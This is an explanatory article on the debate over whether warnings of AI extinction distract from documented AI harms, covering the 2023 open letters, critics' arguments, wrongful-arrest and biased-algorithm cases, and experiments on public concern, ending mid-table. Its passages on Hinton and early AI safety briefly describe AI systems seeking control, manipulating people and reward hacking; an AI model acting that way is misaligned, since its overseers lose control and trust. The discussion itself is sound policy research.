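# The argument that warnings of AI catastrophe distract from present harms

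## The two open letters of 2023 and the people who objected

The distraction argument is that warnings about catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) reduce action on harms that AI already causes. The argument is older than today's AI systems, but it became widely known in spring 2023, when two open letters about extreme risk from AI appeared within ten weeks. Many well-known scientists and executives signed them, but some AI ethics scholars and civil society groups objected that the letters drew the attention of the public and regulators to the wrong danger. The dispute intensified again in autumn 2026.

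Much of the dispute depends on which kind of harm people mean. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is a wider term that covers any risk of harm on a very large scale, including an engineered pandemic that killed tens of millions of people without destroying civilisation. Documented harms are those already traced to AI systems in use, such as biased decisions, wrongful arrests, surveillance and the exploitation of workers.

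### The pause letter

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that the company said showed "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks" (quoted in Willison 2023). OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier and had already set off a race. Google and the Chinese firm Baidu had announced their own chatbots (Semafor, *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that 'surpasses ChatGPT'*), and Microsoft had built OpenAI's technology into its search engine.

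The pause letter is dated 22 March, eight days after the release, and the press took it up on 29 March. It came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for more regulation of AI and which the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found. The institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write common safety protocols for outsiders to audit. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published two days after the first press reports, explained that existing products could stay on the market and most research could go on. Kahn's *Elon Musk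 and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023) pointed out that the letter did not define a model's "power" or explain how anyone would verify a pause.

The letter's grounds were mixed. The signatories asked whether to let machines fill the information channels with propaganda, whether to automate away all the jobs, whether to build nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and whether to risk "loss of control of our civilization". Only the last two questions concern existential risk. The policy proposals were also mixed. They included liability for harm that AI causes, watermarks for synthetic content and new regulators, as well as the tracking of large computing facilities and public money for technical safety research. The letter's notes first cite *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues on the ethical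 problems of large language models, and then *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machines that outthink people.

Bender was unpersuaded, and wrote on Twitter the same day that the harms "have never been about 'too powerful A.I.'" but about the concentration of power, oppression and damage to the information and natural environments. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote that the letter would make existing harms harder to tackle. Longer published replies followed within days.

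By 29 March more than 1,100 people had signed, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the heads of two smaller AI companies and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The Institute's count later reached 31,810. Some signed for reasons other than fear of extinction. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories, got answers from 37 and interviewed 21 of those. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect an apocalypse. They worried about misinformation, lost jobs, concentrated power and the environment, among other things. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. This was a student paper with a small, self-selected sample, so its proportions may not hold for the other early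 signatories, let alone for everyone who signed later. But it shows that some people signed a letter about runaway AI because of harms much closer to those its critics cared about.

### Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement

On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies current AI systems, announced that he had left Google. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he said he wanted to speak about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company, and added that Google had "acted very responsibly". He worried about convincing fakes and lost jobs, but also about a much larger danger. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reported his reasoning that sooner or later someone will build systems that can set their own subgoals, and that such a system will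 learn that gaining more control helps with almost any other goal. If it is also much cleverer than people, it will be good at manipulating them. Hinton called this a relatively imminent "existential threat".

Four weeks later, on 30 May, Hinton's name stood near the top of the extinction statement, organised this time by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI. Its single 22-word sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the preamble to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the text was kept short so that experts who disagreed about much else could show how many of them took those risks seriously. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers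 said they hoped to make the subject more acceptable in public debate.

Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk on the first day. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, writers of standard AI textbooks, specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia. It also lists the chief executives of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), but no leader from Meta signed.

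The two texts differ more than their reputation suggests. The pause letter made a demand that would have burdened the leading companies, and it listed proposed laws. The extinction statement demanded nothing of anyone in particular, and the heads of those companies signed it. It is also the purer example of existential framing, which presents AI mainly as a possible cause of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The statement is a single sentence that does not mention present harms. They appear only in the press release, where the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of grappling with "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" while also confronting the risk to human existence. Bender replied within the day that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from their own practices.

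### Two documented harms

The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams is an example of the harms the critics wanted people to look at instead. Williams, a Black man from a suburb of Detroit, was the first person in the United States publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false face-recognition match. *Williams v. City of Detroit* gives the fullest account and comes from the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him in court. In 2018 a thief took several watches from a shop in Detroit. City police sent a blurry still from the surveillance video to the Michigan State Police, whose face-recognition search returned Williams's expired driving-licence photograph as a possible match. Williams had been nowhere near the shop. Officers put the photograph into a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only in the same poor footage. A detective then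 applied for a warrant and left out facts that would have shown the magistrate how unreliable the search and the line-up were. In January 2020 police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours.

Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000, according to White's *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). The city also agreed to stop arresting people solely on a face-recognition result and to review its cases since 2017. Williams's arrest was the first to become public, but ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists two men whom police arrested earlier, in 2019. By June 2026 the known total in the United States was 15, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). One of Williams's lawyers observed that misidentified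 suspects often face pressure to plead guilty. A guilty plea hides the error, so the total is probably an undercount.

The second case involved health care software, and the people it harmed had no way of knowing. Many American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs, and they use commercial software to choose the patients. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such product, which affected millions of people, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The software gives each patient a risk score. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, a score in the 97th percentile or above puts a patient forward automatically, while a score between the 55th and the 96th leaves the decision partly to the doctor. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with 26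 percent more chronic illnesses around the automatic cut-off.

The bias arose because the designers had the software forecast each patient's future health-care costs and treat the forecast as a measure of need. The software predicted costs equally well for both groups. But Black patients receive less treatment than equally ill white patients, so they cost less, and the software ranked them as healthier than they were. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those the software automatically put forward. The researchers calculated that the figure would have been 46.5 percent without the bias. The manufacturer confirmed the finding on data from more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the team on a version that combined predicted cost with predicted illness, which cut the bias by 86 percent on one measure.

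Both harms had at least a partial remedy, but one took years of litigation to get and the other took a research team to find. Such work needs people, money and the attention of officials, and the distraction argument is a claim about where these go.

### The two research communities

AI ethics researchers mainly study harms of this kind and the companies behind them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the field as drawing on critical theory, social studies of science and technology, and applied ethics. Its members tend to trace a failure to the institutions around a system, and they ask whose interests the system serves. They therefore look for remedies in law, public oversight and giving affected people a say in design. Many work in universities. A well-known centre is the AI Now Institute at New York University,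 which *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) dates to November 2017. Others have worked inside technology companies, sometimes in conflict with their employers. Gebru helped lead Google's AI ethics team until Google fired her, partly over the *Stochastic Parrots* paper. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which started with grants from foundations including Ford and MacArthur.

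AI safety researchers mainly study how to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky supplied the early arguments, and a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned them into an engineering agenda. Its problems include reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, and how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot easily check. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a hostile account, describes the field as having grown up mainly outside universities, with overlapping funding networks. It has also had academic homes, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) reports that the field's money has come from philanthropies concerned with existential risk and that industry leaders have taken an interest.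 Many of the field's people and donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Critics say these ties have made the field uniform in outlook and closed to outsiders. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) records that it has since widened to include governance and the safety of whole systems.

Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same category. Yet of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had published on both sides. The second figure overstates the overlap, because the method counts a researcher as "mixed" for using a few keywords from the other field. Even so, many researchers do not belong to only one camp. A fairly small number of people took part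 in the public quarrel of 2023. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) sorted papers from both fields by how they treat the divide and found that 95.4 percent did not engage with it and only 32 were openly confrontational.

Newspapers and participants often describe that quarrel as one between present and future harms, which conflates four questions that *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) separates: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their effects are, how certain those effects are and how extreme they might be. A biased algorithm in use today, for example, could entrench inequality for generations. People who fear extinction also do not necessarily think it is remote. Hinton once thought machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but by May 2023 he no longer did.

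Prunkl and Whittlestone see the central tension as one between how certain a harm is and how extreme it would be. Someone who multiplies a harm's size by its probability can rank a small chance of extinction above a great many wrongful arrests, while those who distrust probabilities that nobody can check will start with documented harms to identifiable people. The computer scientist Andrew Ng took the latter side when he compared worry about advanced AI to worry about "overpopulation on Mars". Moral priorities also matter, because a person who thinks the worst-off have the first claim on help has reason to work on biased systems whatever the odds of extinction.

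## What the distraction argument claims

The critics of 2023 argued that warnings about extinction made documented harms harder to deal with. This is a claim about cause and effect, and a person can hold any of the priorities described above without accepting it. Most of the critics made the claim in a letter, an interview or a short opinion piece, and few had room to explain how the warnings would have this effect.

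### What the critics said and what they asked for

On 31 March 2023 Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered the pause letter, which had cited their *Stochastic Parrots* paper. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on the site of Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), they wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" already exist and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduced their list of the most pressing harms: the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" to profit a few companies, a flood of synthetic media that damages the information people rely on, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

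According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four agreed with the letter's call for watermarks on synthetic media and had proposed the same thing in 2021. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such proposals and turned the discussion towards imaginary digital minds. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reposted, they called it dangerous "to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They thought such language leads people to trust chatbots too much and to hold the machine responsible instead of its builders. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They rejected the letter's premise that society must adapt to whatever AI companies build, because the race towards larger systems was "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive"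 and people could decide otherwise.

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter's priorities benefited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, and that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a University of Connecticut computer scientist also quoted in the story, does not fit neatly into either camp. Her work, which the letter cited too, had argued that present-day AI could already affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She agreed that AI bears on existential risks but said it did not need to reach human-level intelligence to do so, and she complained that lesser risks never get "Hollywood-level attention". Tegmark replied that citing a researcher meant claiming their support for one sentence, not for the whole letter.

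Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, put the argument most plainly when she said that the pause letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Her concerns were that Google and Microsoft were on course to dominate the American market, that creative workers might lose their jobs, and that companies were exaggerating what their products could do. The last problem required no new law, because the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had just warned AI companies about false claims. She later said, in remarks included in AI Now Institute's *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*, that people like Altman push accountability into the future, and that the discussion should be about faulty predictive policing, racially biased face recognition and misinformation. Her colleague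 Amba Kak said in AI Now Institute's *AI isn't omnipotent. It's janky* that the companies are really scared of "Regulation today".

European critics made similar arguments in different tones. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, asked people to recognise when someone presents science fiction as science and to attend to present problems instead. They did not accuse anyone of bad faith, but Matthias Spielkamp did. He directs AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group that was then pressing for regulation of general-purpose AI, and he said that horror scenarios "are designed to distract us" from dangerous effects that need immediate action. He traced the scenarios to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. AlgorithmWatch declined to support the pause letter.

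Critics talked more about motives after the extinction statement, because the heads of leading AI companies had signed it. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now and president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, pointed out that some of the signatories could stop the work themselves. "We'll know it isn't just theater when they quit their jobs," she said in Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*. She thought the statement drew discussion away from lost jobs, copyright infringement and privacy violations, and that there was already plenty of research to justify regulating these. In a speech in Berlin the following week, which Meyer (2023) covered in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized—it's worse than that*, she added bias, disinformation and the scanning of phones to get round encrypted messaging to her list of harms.

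Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies discriminatory and faulty AI models, said in June that the science-fiction story distracted people from "tractable areas" where they could start work that day. Her point was partly about what regulators know how to do. An agency can order an audit of a hiring tool, but there is no agreed procedure for controlling a machine smarter than people. *Can Humanity Survive AI*, a long magazine story from January 2024 for which Raji and Joy Buolamwini gave interviews, reports that AI ethics researchers often make the charge of distraction and also often argue that talk of extinction oversells the companies' products.

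The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed the argument the same month, in an editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the editors objected that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations, which encourages investment and weakens calls for regulation. They also objected that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about risks and rules. The editorial concluded with a call for "serious discussion about actual risks, and action to contain them", quoted in Price and Connelly's (2023) reply, *Nature and the Machines*.

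In August 2023 Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, published *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* in Scientific American, which later printed it as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". Their main concern was evidence. They wrote that company laboratories produce research reports that outsiders cannot reproduce because the data are secret. In their account, people who fear catastrophe then cite these reports, and regulators end up studying imaginary scenarios. As an example of the result, they gave the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden that summer, which they called toothless. They asked policymakers to rely instead on independent scholarship, including social science, and above all on research into what happens when officials hand decisions to automated systems. The harms they named were the disempowerment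 of poor people and heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families.

Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, was the most specific about what work on documented harms could lose. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an extract from her 2023 book, she wrote that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She did not oppose work against deadly AI. She wrote that governments worried about it could ban lethal autonomous weapons, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had long proposed, and that companies could decline to release the tools they say might end humanity.

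### Five causal claims

These statements contain at least five different causal claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

| Claim | How documented harms lose out | Who made it in 2023 | Does it require intent by companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less public concern | A dramatic future danger takes people's minds off present ones | Whittaker, Baker | No |
| Less lawmaking, enforcement and money | Legislators, agencies and funders spend limited time and budgets on hypothetical dangers | Myers West, Raji, Buolamwini, Bender and Hanna | No |
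| Fewer seats at the table | Officials consult people who build or forecast advanced AI and leave out people who study or suffer present harms | *Nature*'s editors | No |
| More hype and regulatory capture | Warnings make the products look powerful and their makers look like the natural advisers on rules | Baker, Calo, *Nature*'s editors | Only in its strongest versions |
| Misplaced blame | People hold the machine responsible, and its makers escape | Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell | No |

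The claim about lawmaking and money has the simplest mechanism, crowding out, in which one issue gets less action because another uses up a limited resource. A legislature has only so many sitting days, and a foundation has only so much money to give away. The extinction statement asks for a global "priority", and a contributor to Undark argued that because money and attention are finite, prioritizing one issue means losing the good they would have done elsewhere. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* also appealed to finite attention.

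It is much less clear that public concern is limited in the same way, since a person who becomes frightened of AI may start to worry about all of it. Whittaker said in an interview excerpted by The Living Library that "ghost stories are contagious" because being afraid is exciting. This could explain why a story about extinction spreads faster than one about a faulty risk score, but not why people who hear the extinction story would care less about the risk score.

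Seats at a meeting are limited, and civil society groups complained to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, about who was getting them before his AI summit in November 2023. A lost seat supports the distraction argument only if it changes what governments do. A government that hears only from executives might still pass a law against biased hiring software, and campaigners might fill the room and still get nothing.

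Critics usually made the claims of hype and regulatory capture together, but they are separate. The hype claim is that warnings work as advertising. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, and said that it distracted both the public and regulators. The regulatory capture claim is that warnings help companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought that a focus on far-off dangers might give OpenAI and Google cover to keep racing. The reporter for Fast Company, taking up a suggestion of Whittaker's, suggested that a company might be comfortable with rules on long-term risk that Congress could not pass soon, but much less comfortable with rules on present harms that Congress could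 pass quickly. Altman had told the Senate that he favoured licences for AI developers, but had also threatened to withdraw OpenAI's services from the European Union if it regulated too heavily.

### Whether the argument needs bad faith

Spielkamp and Baker said or strongly implied that the distraction was deliberate. Bender and Hanna called it a "maneuver". According to Swoboda and colleagues, Gebru told a conference in June 2023 that existential risk was a diversion by the same people who had put large sums into AI companies. They also summarise a 2024 blog post in which the philosopher David Thorstad extended the suspicion to politicians who would rather discuss a future catastrophe than their own failure to deal with present problems. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff was less sure. He wrote that the signatories of the extinction statement were bluffing, but then told the reporter for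 Popular Science that most of them "mean well".

Myers West's complaint about the pause letter and Buolamwini's about the flow of resources don't depend on anyone's motives. A senator who spends a week on a warning about catastrophe has less time for wrongful arrests, whether or not the warning is sincere. Even regulatory capture can happen without anyone intending it. The head of a large company may sincerely believe that only licensed developers should train powerful systems, and the licence may still keep out smaller rivals.

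Both sides tended to overestimate what evidence about motives could settle. Hinton's resignation from Google makes it hard to treat his warnings as salesmanship, but it has no bearing on whether they drew attention away from biased software. Similarly, a memo that proved an executive's bad faith would show that the executive tried to distract regulators, but not whether the attempt worked.

### The argument as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it

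The critics' statements were short, and philosophers had hardly examined them before 2025, when Swoboda and colleagues rewrote the argument as explicit premises and a conclusion. They drew mainly on the *Nature* editorial, Thorstad's post and a news report about Gebru and other critics. They were not trying to capture any one person's view, and no one named above has to accept the whole of it. One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. In outline the argument runs:

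1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - it lets technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while they argue for self-regulation;
   - it leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks;
   - it leads politicians to aim their bills at AI that may exist later.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from real harms that AI causes today.
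3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the question is whether the premises are true. For each claimed effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has occurred, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have drawn in investors and alarmed researchers at the same time. More investment might also pay for work on present problems. Many others signed the extinction statement alongside the executives. Tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates long before this, usually by playing risks down, so power and money seem a more likely source of executives' influence than talk of extinction.

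Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, the company's chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, because a present harm was hurting the brand. Swoboda and colleagues add that talking up future dangers would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened lawmakers may regulate more. They also point to Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and to Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The veto shows what the governor would accept, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the legislature had already spent time passing the bill.

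They also doubt the premise that links the effects to distraction, because attention is not always fixed, and talking about one danger can draw attention to others. But they concede that the two concerns can compete for the same effort. For example, someone worried about present harms may want developers to remove biased and abusive text from training data, which on some accounts of existential risk would do nothing to reduce that risk. They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", though some trade-off is possible in principle and in practice.

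Two features of the reconstruction narrow that verdict. The first premise requires all four effects, so the argument as written fails if any one is missing. Critics don't need all four to make their case. If politicians wrote their bills for imaginary systems and neglected existing ones, documented harms would get less attention even if investment had never moved. The list of effects also leaves out some of what the critics had said. Buolamwini's worry about where resources go appears only indirectly, and the claim about misplaced blame does not appear at all, so someone could accept every objection that Swoboda and colleagues raise and still think that chatbots get blamed for decisions their makers made.

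A deeper difficulty is that the distraction argument does not have to predict a fall in attention to immediate harms. They defend their verdict by observing that this attention did not fall after 2023 and in some cases grew, citing search trends and continued funding for AI ethics organisations. That evidence would answer only a critic who had predicted a fall.

### Distraction as a comparison with what would have happened

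To say that one thing distracts from another is to compare the actual world with a world that lacks the distraction. Let H stand for the amount of action on documented harms in some country over some period, counted in laws, enforcement cases, grants or whatever else the critic cares about. H(1) is the amount of action with existential framing in public debate. H(0) is the counterfactual amount, which the same country would have seen over the same period without that framing, other things being equal. The distraction argument is true when

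H(1) < H(0)

and the size of the distraction is H(0) − H(1). Researchers can observe only H(1). They have to estimate H(0), and the level of action before the warnings began is a poor estimate of it, because ChatGPT and its rivals would have changed the amount of attention to AI in any case.

A made-up example shows how far a trend can mislead. Take attention as a stand-in for action, and suppose that total attention to AI rises from 100 units to 150 after the warnings begin, while the share that goes to documented harms falls from 80 percent to 60 percent. Attention to documented harms then rises:

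- before: 80% of 100 = 80
- after: 60% of 150 = 90

A rise of ten units in attention to documented harms does not refute the argument, because attention might have risen more without the warnings. Suppose that new products would have pushed the total up to 150 units anyway, and that without the warnings documented harms would have kept their old share of 80 percent. They would then have received 120 units, which is H(0), instead of 90, which is H(1). In that case the warnings reduced attention to documented harms by 30 units, even though that attention grew over the period.

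The falling share does not prove distraction either. Suppose instead that the warnings brought in all 50 new units, because people who had never thought about AI began to read about it. Without the warnings, the total would have stayed at 100 and documented harms would have had 80. H(1) is then 90 and H(0) is 80, so documented harms gained ten units from the warnings the critics object to. The newspaper figures would be the same in both cases.

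The two cases differ in how much of the growth the warnings caused. If documented harms would have kept 80 percent of any total, they would have received 90 units from a counterfactual total of 112.5. The warnings therefore do no net damage only if they account for at least 37.5 of the 50 new units, or three-quarters of the growth. The assumption that the share would have stayed at 80 percent could also be wrong. Even without the warnings, new products might have filled the press with stories about stock prices and homework, and the share for documented harms might have dropped to 60 percent. H(0) would then be 90, the same as H(1), and the warnings would have made no difference.

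The real quantities are far harder to count than these, and attention is only a proxy for action, since people can read a great deal about wrongful arrests while the police go on as before. But under this definition, both sides need to estimate what would have happened otherwise. A critic who points out that a summit gave most of its time to extinction needs an estimate of what the summit would otherwise have discussed, or whether it would have taken place. A defender who points out that grants to AI ethics groups went up needs an estimate of how much they would have gone up anyway. The critics quoted above offered no such estimate in 2023, so Swoboda and colleagues can fairly call the claim unsupported, though their own evidence does not refute it.

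The definition also doesn't specify how bad a distraction must be. A loss of one unit meets it as well as a loss of thirty, but a critic who wants people to stop warning of extinction needs a fairly large loss, or a firm belief that the warnings are empty. If the danger is real, warning of it may justify some lost attention elsewhere. Many of the 2023 statements combined the claim that the warnings were unfounded with the claim that they were distracting. In a speech in Berlin, Whittaker said both that there was no evidence that AI was close to malevolent superintelligence and that talk of it diverted attention. These claims need separate support, because whether a warning is accurate doesn't determine whether it distracts.

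### Restatements in 2025

By 2025 the argument had appeared in academic writing, and its target had widened. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) defended ethical work on the likely effects of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. He reported that some people object even to this work because, they say, it amplifies hype and draws attention away from present harms. This version of the argument applies to any ethics of systems that do not exist yet, whether or not anyone mentions extinction. Lazar answered that such work should be modest about its predictions and limited to a clearly defined technological horizon.

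Civil society groups took the argument in another direction. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticizes these narratives for avoiding democratic questions and trade-offs that no technical fix can settle, and warns against treating superintelligence as inevitable. On this view, they distract from political debate about whether and why to build such systems, a loss that a count of grants or bills would not capture. Gebru and her co-authors made a similar point when they refused to adapt to a future that a few companies had chosen.

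Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis made that year's fullest academic case in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025). The paper sorts risks into observable ones, such as lost jobs, bias and concentrated computing power, and speculative ones, such as a superintelligence with the wrong goals. El Louadi argues that confusing the two has three consequences. Attention and money go to rules for something that does not exist, dominant firms are seen as the only credible guardians of safety and so escape antitrust and privacy law, and the public comes to accept present harms in exchange for avoiding an apocalypse. These consequences match the claims made in 2023 about money, capture and public concern, but El Louadi is more precise about public concern, arguing that people resign themselves to present harms rather than forget them.

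El Louadi calls all three consequences observable but does not compare any of them with what would otherwise have happened. The closest the paper comes is citing a rise in AI research and development spending, from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, as an example of misallocation. That money pays for building AI, so the increase does not show that funding moved from work on bias to work on extinction. Most of the paper argues that catastrophe is unlikely because no system had shown sustained self-improvement by November 2025. Even if correct, this argument would address whether the warnings are true and leave open what they displace.

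## Whether extinction warnings lower public concern about present harms

The claim about public concern is the easiest of the five causal claims to test, because researchers can show people a warning and then ask what worries them. The fullest account of how fear of one danger could make people care less about another is a July 2023 Noema essay by the computer scientist Blake Richards and three co-authors, one of them a vice president at Google.

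The essayists took up an obvious reply to their own view. People who want extinction to be a priority usually want other AI risks to be priorities too, so why not agree to all of it? They answered that people and institutions have finite attention as well as finite money, and that people take cues from each other about what to attend to, so public attention tends to gather in one place. Regulators and academics will then work on only some of the risks, and rules designed for a superintelligence may suit other problems badly. With the steps that other critics took for granted filled in, the chain runs roughly like this:

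1. News media carry alarming stories about extinction.
2. The stories use up some of people's limited attention.
3. People see what others are attending to and follow them, which enlarges the effect.
4. People become less concerned about documented harms.
5. Politicians feel less pressure to act on those harms.

Any of these steps could fail. Even if attention is limited, extinction warnings may not draw it away from present harms. Someone who reads an article about extinction may skip one about interest rates and still read one about face recognition. The essayists also partly conceded that concern about one danger can lead people to others. They wrote that discussion of rogue superintelligence could draw the public and policymakers to AI safety, though they worried that such an emotive subject might backfire.

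### How much of the news was about extinction

The argument first requires extinction to take up a good deal of the news. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected English-language articles that outlets in six countries published online between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to identify the negative effects of AI reported in each article and sort them into seven categories, and they checked samples of the results by hand. This left 12,385 articles that reported at least one negative effect.

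Among the American articles, 37.3 percent covered social, economic and environmental harms such as inequality, 31.1 percent covered malicious use, 20.2 percent covered discrimination and toxic content, and 19.5 percent covered misinformation. Safety failures and limitations, a category that includes extinction and loss of control but also ordinary unreliability, appeared in 20.0 percent. Within that category, left-leaning outlets mostly covered weak guardrails and similar faults, while right-leaning ones wrote more about mass harm or extinction. Extinction therefore appeared in at most a fifth of the articles, and harms closer to the critics' concerns got considerably more coverage.

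This is a rough measure. The researchers could retrieve only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so the sample leans towards free outlets. They also pooled nearly three years of coverage, so the figures can't show whether the share for present harms fell after the open letters. The categories are also broad, so very different stories count as coverage of discrimination. Right-leaning American outlets covered it more often than left-leaning ones (36.1 percent of their articles against 24.9), but much of that coverage concerned alleged bias against conservatives. The left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a false face-recognition match. Only stories like these are about the harms that Buolamwini and Gebru wanted people to look at.

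### Three experiments with headlines

The most direct test of the claim is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

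They assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about immediate risks, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines started as real ones, which the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures:

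- **Capability:** how likely it is that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

In Study 1, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans only the capability question. They then realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2, in May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about likelihood and impact separately. In Study 3, in June, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

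The table shows the effect of the existential headlines in points on the rating scale. The P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjusted P value accounts for the number of tests the researchers ran. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
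| Existential risks, capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
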